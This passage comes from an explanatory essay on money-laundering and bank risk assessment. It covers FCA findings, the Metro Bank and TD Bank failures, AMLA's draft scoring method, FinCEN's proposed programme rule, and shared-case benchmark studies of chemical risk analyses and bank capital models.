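National totals have the same weakness. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) mentions an analysis by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury's agency for financial crime, which linked 33,904 reports filed between September 2023 and December 2025 to suspected digital-asset scams. The reports covered about $12.7 billion of suspicious activity. That total includes only what firms noticed and reported, so the scammers may have moved far more, and some of the reported money may have been legitimate.

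Convictions are more reliable than reports, but they come years later and depend on where the police looked. They are mainly useful for refuting a rating. If a court finds that a gang laundered money for years through a branch that the bank rated as low risk, the bank has good reason to doubt the rating. If no court has found anything, the rating may be right, or laundering may be continuing undetected.

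### What British firms could show

In 2025 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed how firms assess the risk of their whole business and of individual customers. The firms included building societies, investment platforms, custody and fund services, electronic-money firms and wealth managers. The FCA sent them a questionnaire, read their policies and procedures, and interviewed them. It judged its findings against the Money Laundering Regulations 2017, its own rules and guidance, and industry and international guidance.

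Most of the firms had a business-wide assessment, but few had identified the relevant risks and tailored the assessment to their own business. A generic assessment almost necessarily fails the evidence test, because if another firm could use the same text, no fact about the first firm can have affected the rating.

Several firms used both figures and qualitative information to score their inherent risks, controls and residual risks, which suggests that others did not use both. Some firms could not adequately explain how they were managing the risks they had identified. A low residual rating from such a firm is weak evidence of low risk unless its inherent risk was already low, because the firm cannot explain how its controls are supposed to reduce the risk.

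The results were worse on substance. Very few firms had documented any actions resulting from their assessment. The FCA found that firms often considered financial crime when planning their strategy, growth and products, but it saw little evidence of how assessments, decisions and monitoring were connected. Some of these firms may well be managing their risks sensibly without using the assessment.

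Senior managers also seemed to understand fraud better than other financial crime. One would expect this if people learn from outcomes, because fraud leads to complaints and losses that someone has to explain to the board.

The FCA reports its findings as "most", "few" and "very few", without counts, so they cannot be used as estimates for all British firms. The review relied on documents and interviews, which cannot establish whether the controls worked. A firm with excellent controls would have done badly if its written assessment was poor, and a fluent compliance officer might have earned a firm a better result than its controls justified.

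In November 2024 the FCA fined Metro Bank £16.7 million for failures in its automated transaction monitoring, which the bank had introduced in 2016. An error in the data feed left out transactions made on the day a customer opened an account, and later ones until the bank updated the account record. As a result, more than 60 million transactions, worth over £51 billion, were not monitored. Junior staff raised concerns in 2017 and 2018, but the bank did not fix the error until July 2019, and it had no consistent check that all relevant transactions were reaching the system until December 2020. Comparing the number of transactions in the bank's ledger with the number in the monitoring system would have revealed the problem. Reviewing closed alerts would not have, because the missing transactions produced no alerts.

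TD Bank's managers had evidence of weaknesses in its money-laundering controls but did not act on it. The bank pleaded guilty in the United States in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion in total. According to the Department of Justice, its programme appeared adequate on paper, but between January 2018 and April 2024 its automated monitoring left out 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion. Regulators and the bank's own internal auditors had repeatedly raised concerns about the monitoring. Senior executives insisted on keeping the budget flat from year to year, even as the bank's profits and risks grew.

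Both cases were about monitoring rather than the wording of a risk assessment, but they still show what to ask about one. At Metro Bank, the question would have been how anyone knew that the system covered every transaction, and at TD Bank, what had changed since the last audit.

### The dispute over "evidence-based"

AMLA's draft guidelines of April 2026 called for "evidence-based judgements" in scoring risks and an "evidence-based view" of whether controls work. The European Banking Federation objected to both phrases.

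The bankers fear that supervisors will take "evidence" for scores to mean figures alone. They argue that a method without expert judgement is not feasible and would not give meaningful results. They propose "reasoned and appropriately documented judgements" instead, supported by a defined method and governance. They also fear that a large bank would have to produce evidence on a vast number of individual uses of a control. They would rather have firms demonstrate a clear process and governance for deciding whether their controls work.

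In its announcement of the draft guidelines, AMLA (2026) says firms in every sector should meet the same minimum expectations, with allowance for their size, business model and risk profile. *AMLA consults on EU AML business risk assessment guidelines* (Beashel, 2026) describes the aim as a harmonised approach that firms apply consistently across member states. The EMA, a trade body for electronic-money firms, broadly supports the draft's risk-based approach in its *Response to the consultation on the draft Guidelines on business-wide risk assessment* (2026).

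AMLA also uses the expression "evidence-based" in its rules for supervisors, the *Draft RTS on the assessment of the inherent and residual risk profile* (regulatory technical standards). There, evidence-based judgement can rest on an inspection, a review of a particular topic across firms, or an external auditor's assessment, all of which involve a good deal of expert opinion. The worry that "evidence" means only numbers therefore seems exaggerated. Still, AMLA could remove the doubt by saying that expert judgement counts if the expert gives checkable reasons.

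The bankers' wording on controls is a bigger concession than it looks. A firm could show a clear process and good governance by producing a policy, a committee and signed minutes, without having tested anything. The committee could have approved any rating. Regulators and auditors raised concerns about TD Bank for years, so reporting lines alone did not protect it. The practical objection about volume is easier to answer, because firms can test a sample. Sixty cases per important control is manageable for a large bank, and a small firm could test fewer controls. The Federation's separate request that the depth of evidence be proportionate to the firm's size and risks would cover this.

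The other dispute is over the draft's instruction that firms refer "at least" to the data points in AMLA's rules for supervisors. The Federation wants the text to say that firms "may" refer to them where relevant. It says that some figures are irrelevant to some firms, and that the reporting dates may not match the dates of firms' own assessments, so some figures would be out of date, especially in the first assessments in 2027. It also asks whether a firm may leave out a factor it considers immaterial if it writes down why.

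A minimum set of figures prevents firms from choosing only those that suit them. A bank may sincerely believe that hardly any of its customers own companies through complicated chains simply because nobody has counted. The extra work would also be modest for financial firms, whose supervisors will want most of these figures anyway. The draft made less sense for notaries and estate agents, since AMLA has so far written data points only for the financial sector.

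The two sides disagree less than their choice of verbs suggests. Elsewhere in its response, the Federation proposes that firms consider each data point that applies to them and document the result, without reorganising their assessment around AMLA's categories. This would preserve most of the benefit of a minimum, provided that firms could not leave out a figure just because they don't collect it.

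AMLA appears to have kept the main part of its requirement on controls. According to Paperjam, the final guidelines require more than proof of a process.

### The American proposal

The United States is moving towards giving firms more protection from second-guessing. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a rule that distinguishes between establishing an anti-money-laundering programme and maintaining it. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains the distinction. To establish a programme, a firm must design one with four parts:

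- policies, procedures and controls, including a process for assessing risk;
- independent testing;
- a compliance officer located in the United States;
- continuing training for employees.

The firm must also update the programme's design as its risks change. To maintain the programme, the firm must carry it out "in all material respects".

For banks, the distinction affects when regulators act. If a bank has properly established its programme, FinCEN would generally not take enforcement action, and neither FinCEN nor agencies acting on its behalf would take significant supervisory action, unless the bank has a "significant or systemic" failure to maintain it. Federal banking supervisors would normally have to give FinCEN's director 30 days' notice before taking such action, so that the director could comment.

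FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026) would require a firm's risk assessment to cover much the same factors as in Britain and the EU, and to take account of national priorities that FinCEN publishes. Firms would have to update the assessment promptly after any change that they know, or have reason to know, significantly alters their risks. FinCEN explains in the same document that it withdrew its July 2024 proposal, which would also have required firms to update the assessment periodically and to consider the reports they had filed.

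FinCEN proposed the change because it thinks firms are best placed to identify and evaluate their own risks, and should spend more on high-risk customers and less on low-risk ones. A bank that expects criticism for any missing form will keep its staff working on forms. National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) notes that FinCEN also accepts that no firm can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction. A supervisor who treated each missed transaction as a breach would probably receive a very large number of precautionary reports.

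How much protection a bank gets depends on how strictly supervisors judge the design of its programme. A bank with a careless risk assessment has arguably not established a programme, and so could not rely on the limit. But the proposal aims to stop examiners and auditors from substituting their subjective judgement for the firm's. An auditor may use objective criteria to check whether the firm has carried out and resourced a programme that matches its risk assessment. If the assessment is wrong, a programme can match it and still fail to address the main risks.

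This gap is only partial. Mondaq's *FinCEN Proposes Fundamental Reform Of AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) lists FinCEN's examples of material failures, including gaps in the risk assessment that leave higher risks inadequately covered and repeated failures to carry out controls for lack of resources. TD Bank's monitoring would surely have fit the second example. A smaller failure that has not yet become systemic is a harder case. In the terms of Coglianese and Lazer's model, the proposal lowers the expected penalty for planning and then not acting, as long as the inaction stays below the threshold.

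FinCEN also says it shares the industry's concerns about applying model risk management to these programmes. Model risk management is a set of principles under which banks test and document their statistical models. Lighter demands would save effort, but Metro Bank's example suggests that the basic checks on monitoring software should be the last to be dropped.

None of this is in force. Comments closed on 9 June 2026, and the final rule would take effect 12 months after FinCEN issues it, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN's Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026). The Federal Reserve did not join the other banking agencies' companion proposal in April but published its own in July. Morrison Foerster still described the agencies' texts as proposals in its newsletter of 26 October 2026. FinCEN still penalises wilful breaches. In August it fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, its largest penalty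 against a securities broker-dealer and its second action against the firm.

### A common score for supervisors

AMLA's approach to the comparability problem is to have supervisors calculate the ratings themselves. Article 40(2) of Directive 2024/1640 requires AMLA to write a common method for scoring each firm's inherent and residual risk. National supervisors currently use different methods, and AMLA says their results are not comparable, so supervisors' methods have the same problem as those firms design for themselves.

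The draft standard covers only financial firms; another will follow for other sectors. It relies on data such as the number of customers in each country, the number of companies with complex ownership, and the value of prepaid cards issued in a year. Most firms would supply no more than 100 to 150 data points, which AMLA says is well below what most supervisors request today. Supervisors may also get figures from external auditors or from the national agency that receives suspicious activity reports. Supervisors would not rely on firms' own risk assessments.

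Articles 2 to 4 set out the calculation:

1. Supervisors turn the data points into risk indicators and score each from 1 (lowest risk) to 4, using fixed thresholds.
2. They average the indicators into four categories: customers, products and services, countries, and distribution channels. Each indicator has a weight from 1 to 5.
3. They average the four categories into an inherent risk score, giving more weight to the categories with higher scores.
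4. If the score is misleading, because of national circumstances or something they have learned about the firm, they may move it up or down by one risk level at most, and must record why.
5. They score the firm's controls from 1 (best) to 4 in a similar way. They may correct a category's score if an inspection or an external audit shows that it is wrong. Worse categories again get more weight.
6. If the control score is higher (worse) than the inherent score, the residual score equals the inherent score. Otherwise it is the average of the two.

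A risk score below 1.75 is low, 1.75 to just under 2.5 is medium, 2.5 to just under 3.25 is substantial, and 3.25 or higher is high.

Suppose a payment firm that works through corner shops scores 4 for channels, 2.5 for customers, 2 for products and 1 for countries. A plain average gives 2.38, which is medium. The draft leaves the weights to AMLA, but suppose any category scoring 2.5 or more counts double. The result is (2 × 4 + 2 × 2.5 + 2 + 1) / 6 = 2.67, which is substantial. The highest score therefore has more influence than in a plain average, but it doesn't decide the whole result as it would if the other scores were ignored.

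If the firm's controls score 1.8, its residual score is (2.67 + 1.8) / 2, or about 2.2, which is medium. Even perfect controls would only lower it to 1.8, which is still medium. Because the method averages the two scores, controls can remove at most half of the distance between the inherent score and 1. A firm needs an inherent score below 2.5 to get a low residual rating, so no firm with substantial or high inherent risk can get one. In the earlier example, the method with a 60% reduction moved a firm from high to low.

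Judgement can still change the result. If the supervisor moves this firm's inherent risk up one level, the draft sets the new score at 3.25, the lowest value in the high band. The residual score becomes 2.53, which falls in the substantial band. AMLA's explanation of the draft also applies the one-category limit on adjustments to control scores, but the article on controls states no limit. National supervisors could therefore differ on whether the limit applies to controls, and it would be better to settle this before scoring starts.

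Under the rule in step 6, a firm with poor controls can improve them without lowering its residual score. This firm's controls could improve from 4, the worst possible score, to 2.67 with no effect on the residual score. The rule makes sense as arithmetic, since bad controls cannot create more risk than there was to begin with. But a manager who has to justify a budget would see no improvement in the residual score until the controls were moderately good. The separate grade for controls, from A to D, would show some of the improvement.

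The main gain from automated scoring is comparability. Two firms in the same sector with the same data would get the same scores anywhere in the EU, and neither could skew the result by choosing its own weights. Firms would still supply much of the data, so a bank that had miscounted its foreign customers would get a precise but wrong score, though an inspector could find that error by recounting them.

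The method leaves out much of what a firm knows about itself. An employee may know that one agent's customers always arrive in the same van, but no data point records this. The method also scores features separately, so it misses combinations of them. A new product may be on sale for a year or two before AMLA adds a data point for it. A good assessment by the firm can cover all of these.

Fixed scores also do not solve the shortage of outcome data. AMLA can make every supervisor give prepaid cards the same weight, but nobody can check that weight against the amount of money laundered through them. If the weight is wrong, all the scores will be wrong in the same direction, and the error will be harder to notice because no disagreement between methods will prompt anyone to look for it.

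AMLA will set the thresholds and weights again for each review cycle because risks change. A firm's score could rise between cycles even if the firm had done nothing differently. Comparisons over time will be reliable only if supervisors recalculate the old scores with the new weights.

Supervisors will use the scores to plan inspections. They will also use the method to choose the forty high-risk institutions that AMLA will supervise directly from 2028, as Agence Europe's *AMLA will directly supervise forty of EU’s most complex and risky financial institutions* reports. AMLA planned to test the method with national supervisors during 2026. If the European Commission approves the draft, it would apply from 31 December 2027, and the first scores would be due within nine months. Most firms would get a new score every year, but very small firms and some low-risk ones could wait three years unless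 something important changed.

Firms will still have to write their own assessments, and supervisors could learn more from reading these alongside the common method's ratings than from either alone. If a bank rates its own risk as low and the common method rates it as substantial, the supervisor can investigate why the ratings differ. The bank may have evidence about its controls that the data points do not capture, or it may have underestimated its risk.

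### National risk assessments

Governments have the same difficulty with their own assessments. The Financial Action Task Force expects each country to assess its risk of money laundering, and firms are supposed to take the result into account. Its guidance treats risk as a function of threat (who wants to launder money), vulnerability (what makes it possible) and consequence (the harm it does). Governments can assess these in many ways. For example, one may rank sectors by how many suspicious transaction reports they file, while another may ask a panel of officials to vote.

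Ferwerda and Reuter (2022), in *National Assessments of Money Laundering Risks*, compared the published assessments of eight countries with large or important financial systems: Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. They found very different approaches and no shared idea of what a risk assessment should measure. The governments relied mostly on expert opinion but did not collect it with the methods that specialists recommend, and they misinterpreted data from suspicious activity reports. They had these problems despite having access to police files and intelligence that banks do not see, so a lack of information about crime probably does not fully explain firms' weak assessments.

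Weaknesses in a national risk assessment can carry over into firms' own assessments. Suppose a government rates estate agents as low risk because they file few reports of suspicious activity. They may file few because they rarely look for it. An estate agent could then cite the national assessment to support a low rating for his own business, and would have even less reason to look.

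## Testing whether different assessors agree on the same case

Ferwerda and Reuter's comparison of national assessments could not show how much the choice of method affected the ratings, because the eight countries also differ in how much laundering they attract. Comparing firms' published assessments has the same problem, because firms differ in risk as well as in method.

A shared-case test avoids this problem. Several assessors receive the same case, and each assesses it with their own method. Since the risk is identical, any disagreement must come from the assessors. A supervisor could, for example, send ten payment firms the same file on an invented firm and ask each for a residual risk rating. The test works without anyone knowing the true risk, so it suits risks with few recorded outcomes, such as money laundering and chemical disasters.

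### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre coordinated a benchmark exercise of this kind on major chemical hazards between 1988 and 1990. It ran a second one, the ASSURANCE project, with Denmark's Risø National Laboratory from 1998 to 2001. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven teams analysed the same ammonia store for ASSURANCE.

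The teams came from six European countries and included a university, a consultancy and Britain's safety regulator. The plant had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes of ammonia, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and trucks. All the teams received the same documents, could visit the site once, and saw the answers to each other's questions. They also used the same invented population figures.

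Each team then used its own methods to work out what could go wrong, how often, and how far the ammonia would spread. The teams' lists of accidents differed in detail, but every team found the most important ones. The organisers also had every team assess the same eleven accidents so that the numbers could be compared accident by accident.

Six teams estimated frequencies. Their first estimates for a break in one 10-inch pipe differed by a factor of 20,000. One team had analysed 10 metres of pipe and others 800 or 900. One assumed that the pipe was in use for 20 hours a year, another for 8,000. These are facts about the plant, and a team working for its owner could simply have asked. The organisers therefore fixed the pipe lengths, the hours of use and the number of deliveries, and the teams recalculated. The table shows the highest estimate divided by the lowest, before and after:

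| Accident | Own assumptions | Common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Break in the 10-inch discharge pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Break in the 8-inch feed pipe | 42 | 26 |
| Break at the truck unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

For most of the accidents, the estimates now lay within a factor of 10 to 100 of each other. They still differed partly because teams used different failure databases or took different numbers from the same one, and because only some teams adjusted the figures for corrosion and vibration.

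The truck unloading arm remained an exception because one team included the chance of a truck moving while still connected and of someone fitting a flange badly. No general data exist on these causes, so the team guessed, and its guesses dominated its estimate. Without that team, the spread would have been a factor of 40. But its estimate may have been the most complete of the six as well as the least certain, so discarding it just for being far from the others would be a mistake.

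After the recalculation with common assumptions, one team's estimate for the truck tank rose more than 600-fold, and the spread between the teams grew. Fixing some inputs can widen the spread if two differences between the teams had been cancelling each other out.

### Consequences, rankings and decisions

The teams also disagreed about consequences. They calculated how far from the plant the ammonia would reach 6,200 parts per million, enough to kill about 1% of people within half an hour. Their estimates ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres for the rupture of a pressurised tank in unfavourable weather, and from 65 metres to 10 kilometres for a ship's tank spilling onto water. Experts did not understand this second kind of spill well, and the teams' estimates of how much of the ammonia would evaporate ranged from 8% to 60%.

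Some of the disagreement was about what terms meant. For the refrigerated tank, some teams took "catastrophic rupture" to mean that the whole contents escaped at once. Others assumed that the steel tank burst but the concrete wall around it held the liquid. One assumed a hole covering 40% of the roof. Lauridsen and colleagues rate the definition of the accident as the most important source of uncertainty in the calculated risk, above failure data and the choice of model for the gas cloud. The results were much closer where the physics was simple and the question clear, as with the flow from a short pipe.

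Despite the spread in their frequency estimates, the six teams agreed fairly well on which accidents were more likely. In the first round, all six ranked the rupture of a truck's tank as the least likely, and four ranked a break at the ship unloading arm as the most likely. The seventh team counted how many independent failures would have to coincide for each accident instead of calculating frequencies. It got almost the reverse order, with the truck's tank among the most likely accidents and the ship's arm among the least. It ignored how strong each safeguard was, so two weak barriers counted for more than one very reliable barrier. Comparing only the other six teams would not have shown how much the ranking depended on their shared approach.

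Whether the disagreements matter depends on the decision. Under the Dutch rules of the time, planners used the line around a new plant where a resident's yearly risk of death falls to one in a million. The teams' average distances to that line ranged from 820 to 1,676 metres, so the choice of team could decide whether a developer got permission to build houses a kilometre away. The Dutch also limited the risk of accidents with many victims. At a frequency of once in 100,000 years, the limit was 10 people, and the teams' estimates ran from 20 to 2,000. They differed by a factor of 100, yet every team would have told the planner that the plant exceeded the limit. (The organisers had deliberately placed more people near the plant than in reality, to bring out differences between the teams.)

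### Thirty-two banks and the same borrowers

Banks' internal models are easier to compare, because they estimate the same few quantities for every loan. The probability of default is the chance that the borrower fails to pay within a year. The loss given default is the share of the loan that the bank would lose if that happened. A formula in the Basel accords turns these into a risk weight. If a €100 million loan has a weight of 40%, it adds €40 million to the bank's risk-weighted assets, and the bank needs capital of at least 8% of that, or €3.2 million. For a given probability of default, the weight is proportional to the loss given default, so a bank that expects to lose 45% of a loan in a default needs 2.25 times as much capital for it as one that expects to lose 20%.

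The Basel Committee, the body of central banks and supervisors that writes the accords, tested these estimates on a "hypothetical portfolio" of real borrowers. Its *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) covers 32 large banks from 13 jurisdictions. Each bank received a list of 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 companies, and reported its estimates for those it had lent to. For most of the exercise, the banks had to treat each loan as unsecured so that differences in collateral would not affect the result.

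As in the ammonia project, the banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed on how risky they were. They disagreed most about losses on loans to governments. Even among the middle half of the banks, estimates of the loss given default for the same government often differed by 25 to 35 percentage points. Many banks gave one fixed value to most of the portfolio rather than distinguishing between borrowers.

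The Committee then replaced one of the two estimates with the group's median to see how much disagreement remained. The figures are standard deviations of the banks' typical deviation from the median risk weight:

| | Governments | Banks | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks' own estimates | 110% | 43% | 22% |
| Same probability of default for all | 57% | 31% | 16% |
| Same loss given default for all | 31% | 24% | 14% |

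Agreeing on the loss given default would have helped more in every column. Banks also had the least data for this estimate, because governments and large companies rarely default.

To estimate the effect on capital, the Committee assumed that every bank had capital worth 10% of its risk-weighted assets, then replaced its risk weights on these three kinds of loan with the median. Of the 32 banks, 22 would have stayed within one percentage point of 10%. At the extremes, one would have fallen to 7.8% and another risen to 11.8%. This assumes that each bank deviates from the median on all its loans to governments, banks and companies as it did on the list, and that it is average in everything else. If banks deviated in the same way on mortgages and other lending, the differences would be considerably larger.

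The Committee visited 12 of the banks to find out why they differed. Some had used defaults by small companies to estimate losses on large ones. Two had used data that stopped before the latest global financial crisis. Estimates from banks that relied on judgement varied more in both directions than those from the rest, but were not consistently more lenient or more cautious. Some banks had also submitted wrong data, which the Committee would not have learned from the spreadsheets alone.

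Some of the difference in method came from national supervisors' rules rather than the banks' own choices. Some supervisors let banks wait until a household loan is up to 180 days overdue before treating it as a default, while others set the limit at 90 days. Two banks could therefore each apply their own rules correctly and still produce different figures for the same household.

Traded positions such as bonds, shares and derivatives need different models, which estimate how much the bank could lose when prices move. The Committee tested these separately. Its first report, the Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency assessment programme (RCAP)* (2013), appeared in January, and the Open Risk Manual's *BCBS 240* records that 15 banks took part. The spread was similar to the one for loans. In December, the Basel Committee's *Second report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets*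 (2013) extended the test to more representative and complex positions. The Committee found that disagreement typically grows with complexity. It also stressed that hypothetical portfolios show how far results could vary, which may be more or less than they vary in practice. For example, a bank's unusual model for one exotic derivative has little effect if the bank never trades that derivative.

In the European Union, the European Banking Authority (EBA) repeats such tests every year. The EBA's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026), published in June, covers banks' internal models for traded positions. The banks report an initial market value for the hypothetical positions as well as risk measures such as value-at-risk, a loss that the bank expects to exceed on only a few days in a hundred. The EBA looks for outliers, and national supervisors use the benchmarks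 to assess their banks. The market value is a useful check because a bank that misprices a simple bond has probably misread the description, in which case its risk figure is little evidence about its model. Repeating the exercise also lets supervisors see whether an outlying bank has changed its model or can explain why it has not.

### Splitting a gap between method and risk

A shared case can also help to explain why two firms' published results differ. Suppose, in an invented example, that two banks report different average risk weights for their own loans, and a supervisor then asks both to rate one shared portfolio:

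| | Own portfolio | Shared portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 30% | 35% |
| Bank B | 45% | 42% |

The published weights differ by 15 percentage points. On the shared portfolio, the banks still differ by 7 points, which can only come from method because the loans are the same. If method also accounts for 7 points of the published difference, the other 8 come from what the banks hold. Bank B's loans are then riskier than Bank A's, but by only about half as much as the published weights imply.

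This result depends on the assumption that Bank B's method adds 7 points to any portfolio. The method might instead multiply every weight by 42/35, or 1.2. In that case, Bank A would have rated Bank B's loans at 45/1.2 = 37.5%, so method and holdings would each account for 7.5 points. Bank B would have rated Bank A's loans at 36%, and a comparison based on those loans attributes 6 points to method and 9 to holdings. These answers are close enough that a supervisor could accept any of them.

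The assumption fails more seriously if the methods differ only for some types of loan. Suppose the shared portfolio contains only loans to companies, and both banks rate mortgages identically. If mortgages make up half of each bank's own portfolio, the difference in method may explain only 3.5 points of the gap between those portfolios, and holdings the other 11.5. But if the banks disagree mainly about small businesses and the shared portfolio has none, method could explain nearly the whole gap.

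The supervisor can avoid the assumption by having Bank A rate a random sample of Bank B's loans. If Bank A puts them at 39%, the difference in method accounts for 45 − 39 = 6 points on Bank B's loans, and the difference in holdings accounts for the other 39 − 30 = 9. Bank A would need access to Bank B's files, so the supervisor may have to remove the borrowers' names or run Bank A's model itself.

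The Basel Committee studied the same problem using supervisory data on about 100 banks. It attributed up to three quarters of the variation in average risk weights for loans to differences in what the banks held, and the rest to the practices of banks and supervisors. The three-quarters figure depends partly on judgement. One calculation put the share due to the mix of loan types, such as mortgages or loans to companies, at about half. The Committee's tentative view was that risk and practice contributed about equally to the variation within each type, which added another quarter to the share due to risk. If practice mattered more than that within each type, the share due to real risk would be smaller.

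### Why agreement is weak evidence of accuracy

In the ammonia project, two teams gave the same estimate for a break at the ship unloading arm, 0.00048 a year, because both assumed eight ship visits a year and six failures in every 100,000 visits. An error in that failure rate would make both estimates wrong, so their agreement is not evidence that the rate was right. Banks that buy the same outside data, or firms that hire the same consultant to write their money-laundering assessments, can also agree because they share a source.

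The banking study could not check accuracy either. As the Committee points out, two banks may report identical risk-weighted assets that both rest on faulty estimates. The study's median was the middle estimate among the banks that had lent to each borrower. Banks that thought a borrower too risky to lend to gave no estimate, so the median may be somewhat optimistic.

Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because if one team expects an accident once in a thousand years and another expects the same accident once in a million, at least one is badly wrong. Teams may also underestimate their own uncertainty. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier European exercise on the reliability of engineering systems, in which each team stated a margin of error for its own estimate. The margins were much narrower than the differences between the teams' estimates.

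Assessors also know they are being tested, so a firm may put its best people on the shared case and give them much more time than an ordinary assessment gets. The Committee reduced this problem by asking banks only about borrowers they had lent to, so that they could report the estimates already in their capital calculations. This does not help if banks had set those estimates too low to save capital, and detecting that takes other methods.

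Finally, the shared cases may not resemble the cases that matter. The Committee needed borrowers that many banks had in common, so it had to choose large, well-known ones. The list covered 44% of the average bank's lending to governments but less than 10% of its lending to companies. Banks that agree about a famous multinational may still disagree about a family-owned builder, for which each has to rely on its own records.

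### How to run a shared-case test

The same design could work for money laundering, where a trade association or a supervisor could write the case. The chemical and banking exercises suggest some practical rules:

1. Use several cases, and make most of them ordinary. A single dramatic case reveals little about how assessors handle the work they do every week. Include at least one for which the organisers know the answer, such as a disguised version of a firm where investigators later uncovered laundering. This is the only part of the test that can measure accuracy.

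2. Settle the facts and the vocabulary before anyone starts. Ask each participant to state the basic figures back, such as how many customers the firm has and which of them count as high-risk. Otherwise the test will mostly measure how people read an unclear document, as it did with the length of the ammonia pipes.

3. Run two rounds. In the first, participants choose their own inputs and methods. In the second, they use common inputs. Comparing the spread in the two rounds shows roughly how much of the disagreement comes from the inputs and how much from the rest of the method. Running only the second round would hide choices that participants make freely in real assessments.

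4. Collect the intermediate results as well as the final rating. If a firm reports its factor scores, its weights and its credit for controls, the organisers can change one at a time, as the Committee did with its two estimates.

5. Have two teams apply the same method independently. Chemical engineers have found that different analysts can get significantly different results from the same computer program. Without this check, the organisers may blame a method for what is really inconsistency among the people using it.

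6. Make the test resemble normal work, with the usual staff and the usual time. Where possible, slip the case in among real ones without announcing it, like the drug company's manager who hid weak samples among the ordinary batches.

7. Ask for a range as well as a single figure. If most participants' ranges exclude most of the others' answers, they are overconfident, and a reader should widen the ranges in their real assessments too.

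8. Compare levels, rankings and decisions separately. A firm that only wants to know which of its risks to tackle first can tolerate a good deal of disagreement about levels if the ranking is stable. A firm that has to stay below a fixed limit cannot.

9. Talk to the outliers before correcting them. An outlier may have made a typing error, or may have thought of the truck that drives off with the hose attached.

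10. Do not reward participants for being close to the median. The Committee worried that published benchmarks could turn into "safe harbour" estimates, which banks would adopt because nobody would question them. The next test would then show excellent agreement, and the organisers would have lost their means of finding out whether anyone had an independent reason for the number.

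## Detecting methods chosen to flatter the firm: bank capital models

The Basel Committee's test with 32 banks could not establish whether any of them had chosen its method to save capital. A bank may have an optimistic model because it has little data, because it knows its borrowers well, or because its managers preferred the model that needed less capital. Outsiders cannot observe managers' motives, but they can check whether a bank's model is most optimistic where that saves the bank the most money.

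Banking suits this kind of check because banks report exact numbers, anyone can calculate how much a lower number saves the bank, and borrowers eventually either repay or default.

### From an estimate to a capital requirement

A bank's capital is, roughly, its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before they reach depositors or taxpayers. Basel II gave banks two ways to calculate how much capital they need for their loans. Under the standardised approach, regulators set the risk weights, such as 100% for an unsecured loan to an unrated company. Under the internal ratings-based approach, the weight depends on the bank's own estimates. In the foundation version, the bank estimates only the probability of default, while in the advanced version it also estimates the loss given default and how much the borrower will owe at default.

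Weber explains in *New Governance, Financial Regulation, and Challenges to Legitimacy* (2010) that by the 1990s banking had become too complex for regulators to measure its risks from outside, so they turned to banks' own models.

Suppose a bank using the foundation version makes an unsecured loan of €100 million to a company and puts its probability of default (PD) at 0.38%. Under the Basel II formula, the calculation runs as follows:

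1. The bank converts the PD into a default rate for a year so bad that only one in a thousand would be worse. This rate is N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)], where N is the cumulative normal distribution and G its inverse. R describes how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together. Regulators set it by formula, at about 0.22 for this borrower, which gives a bad-year default rate of about 8.3%.
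2. It multiplies this by the loss given default, which regulators fix at 45% in the foundation version. The result is a loss of 3.75% of the loan.
3. It subtracts the loss expected in an ordinary year, 0.38% × 45% = 0.17%, which the interest on the loan should cover. This leaves 3.58%.
4. It adjusts for the length of the loan, here two and a half years, and multiplies by a general factor of 1.06, which later rules dropped. The requirement comes to 5.19%, or €5.19 million.
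5. Since required capital is 8% of risk-weighted assets, the loan counts as €65 million of them and has a risk weight of 65%.

If the bank had put the PD at 0.54%, it would have needed €6.09 million. The lower estimate saves €0.9 million of capital, which the bank can pay out to shareholders or use to support more lending. It also makes the loan look more profitable. If the loan earns €600,000 a year, the return on capital is 11.6% with the lower estimate and 9.9% with the higher one.

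### German borrowers with two kinds of lender

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied German banks during a period when only some of a bank's risk estimates affected its capital requirement. When Germany introduced Basel II in 2007, 45 of the 1,603 banks in their data applied to use internal models. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, typically over about five years. While a portfolio was waiting for approval, the bank still reported probabilities of default (PDs) for its borrowers, but they did not affect its capital requirement.

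The researchers used the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million for the years 2008 to 2012. They looked for companies that borrowed in the same year from two of these banks, one with an approved portfolio and the other with a portfolio still awaiting approval. Both banks had to estimate the same company's PD, but only the estimates for approved portfolios determined capital. Those estimates were 22 to 29% lower. Correcting an error of that size for the median loan would raise its capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5%.

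The approved portfolios had an average estimated probability of default (PD) of 1.8%, compared with 2.6% for the portfolios awaiting approval, yet more of the borrowers in the approved portfolios defaulted in every year of the study.

The formula gives banks the strongest incentive to underestimate the PDs of their safest borrowers, because a small reduction there saves the most capital. Behn and colleagues sorted the approved loans into four equal groups by reported PD and compared the estimates with the defaults that followed. Capital is per €100 of unsecured lending:

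| Reported PD | Actual default rate as a multiple of the reported PD | Capital using reported PDs | Capital using actual default rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | about 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1 to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4 to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

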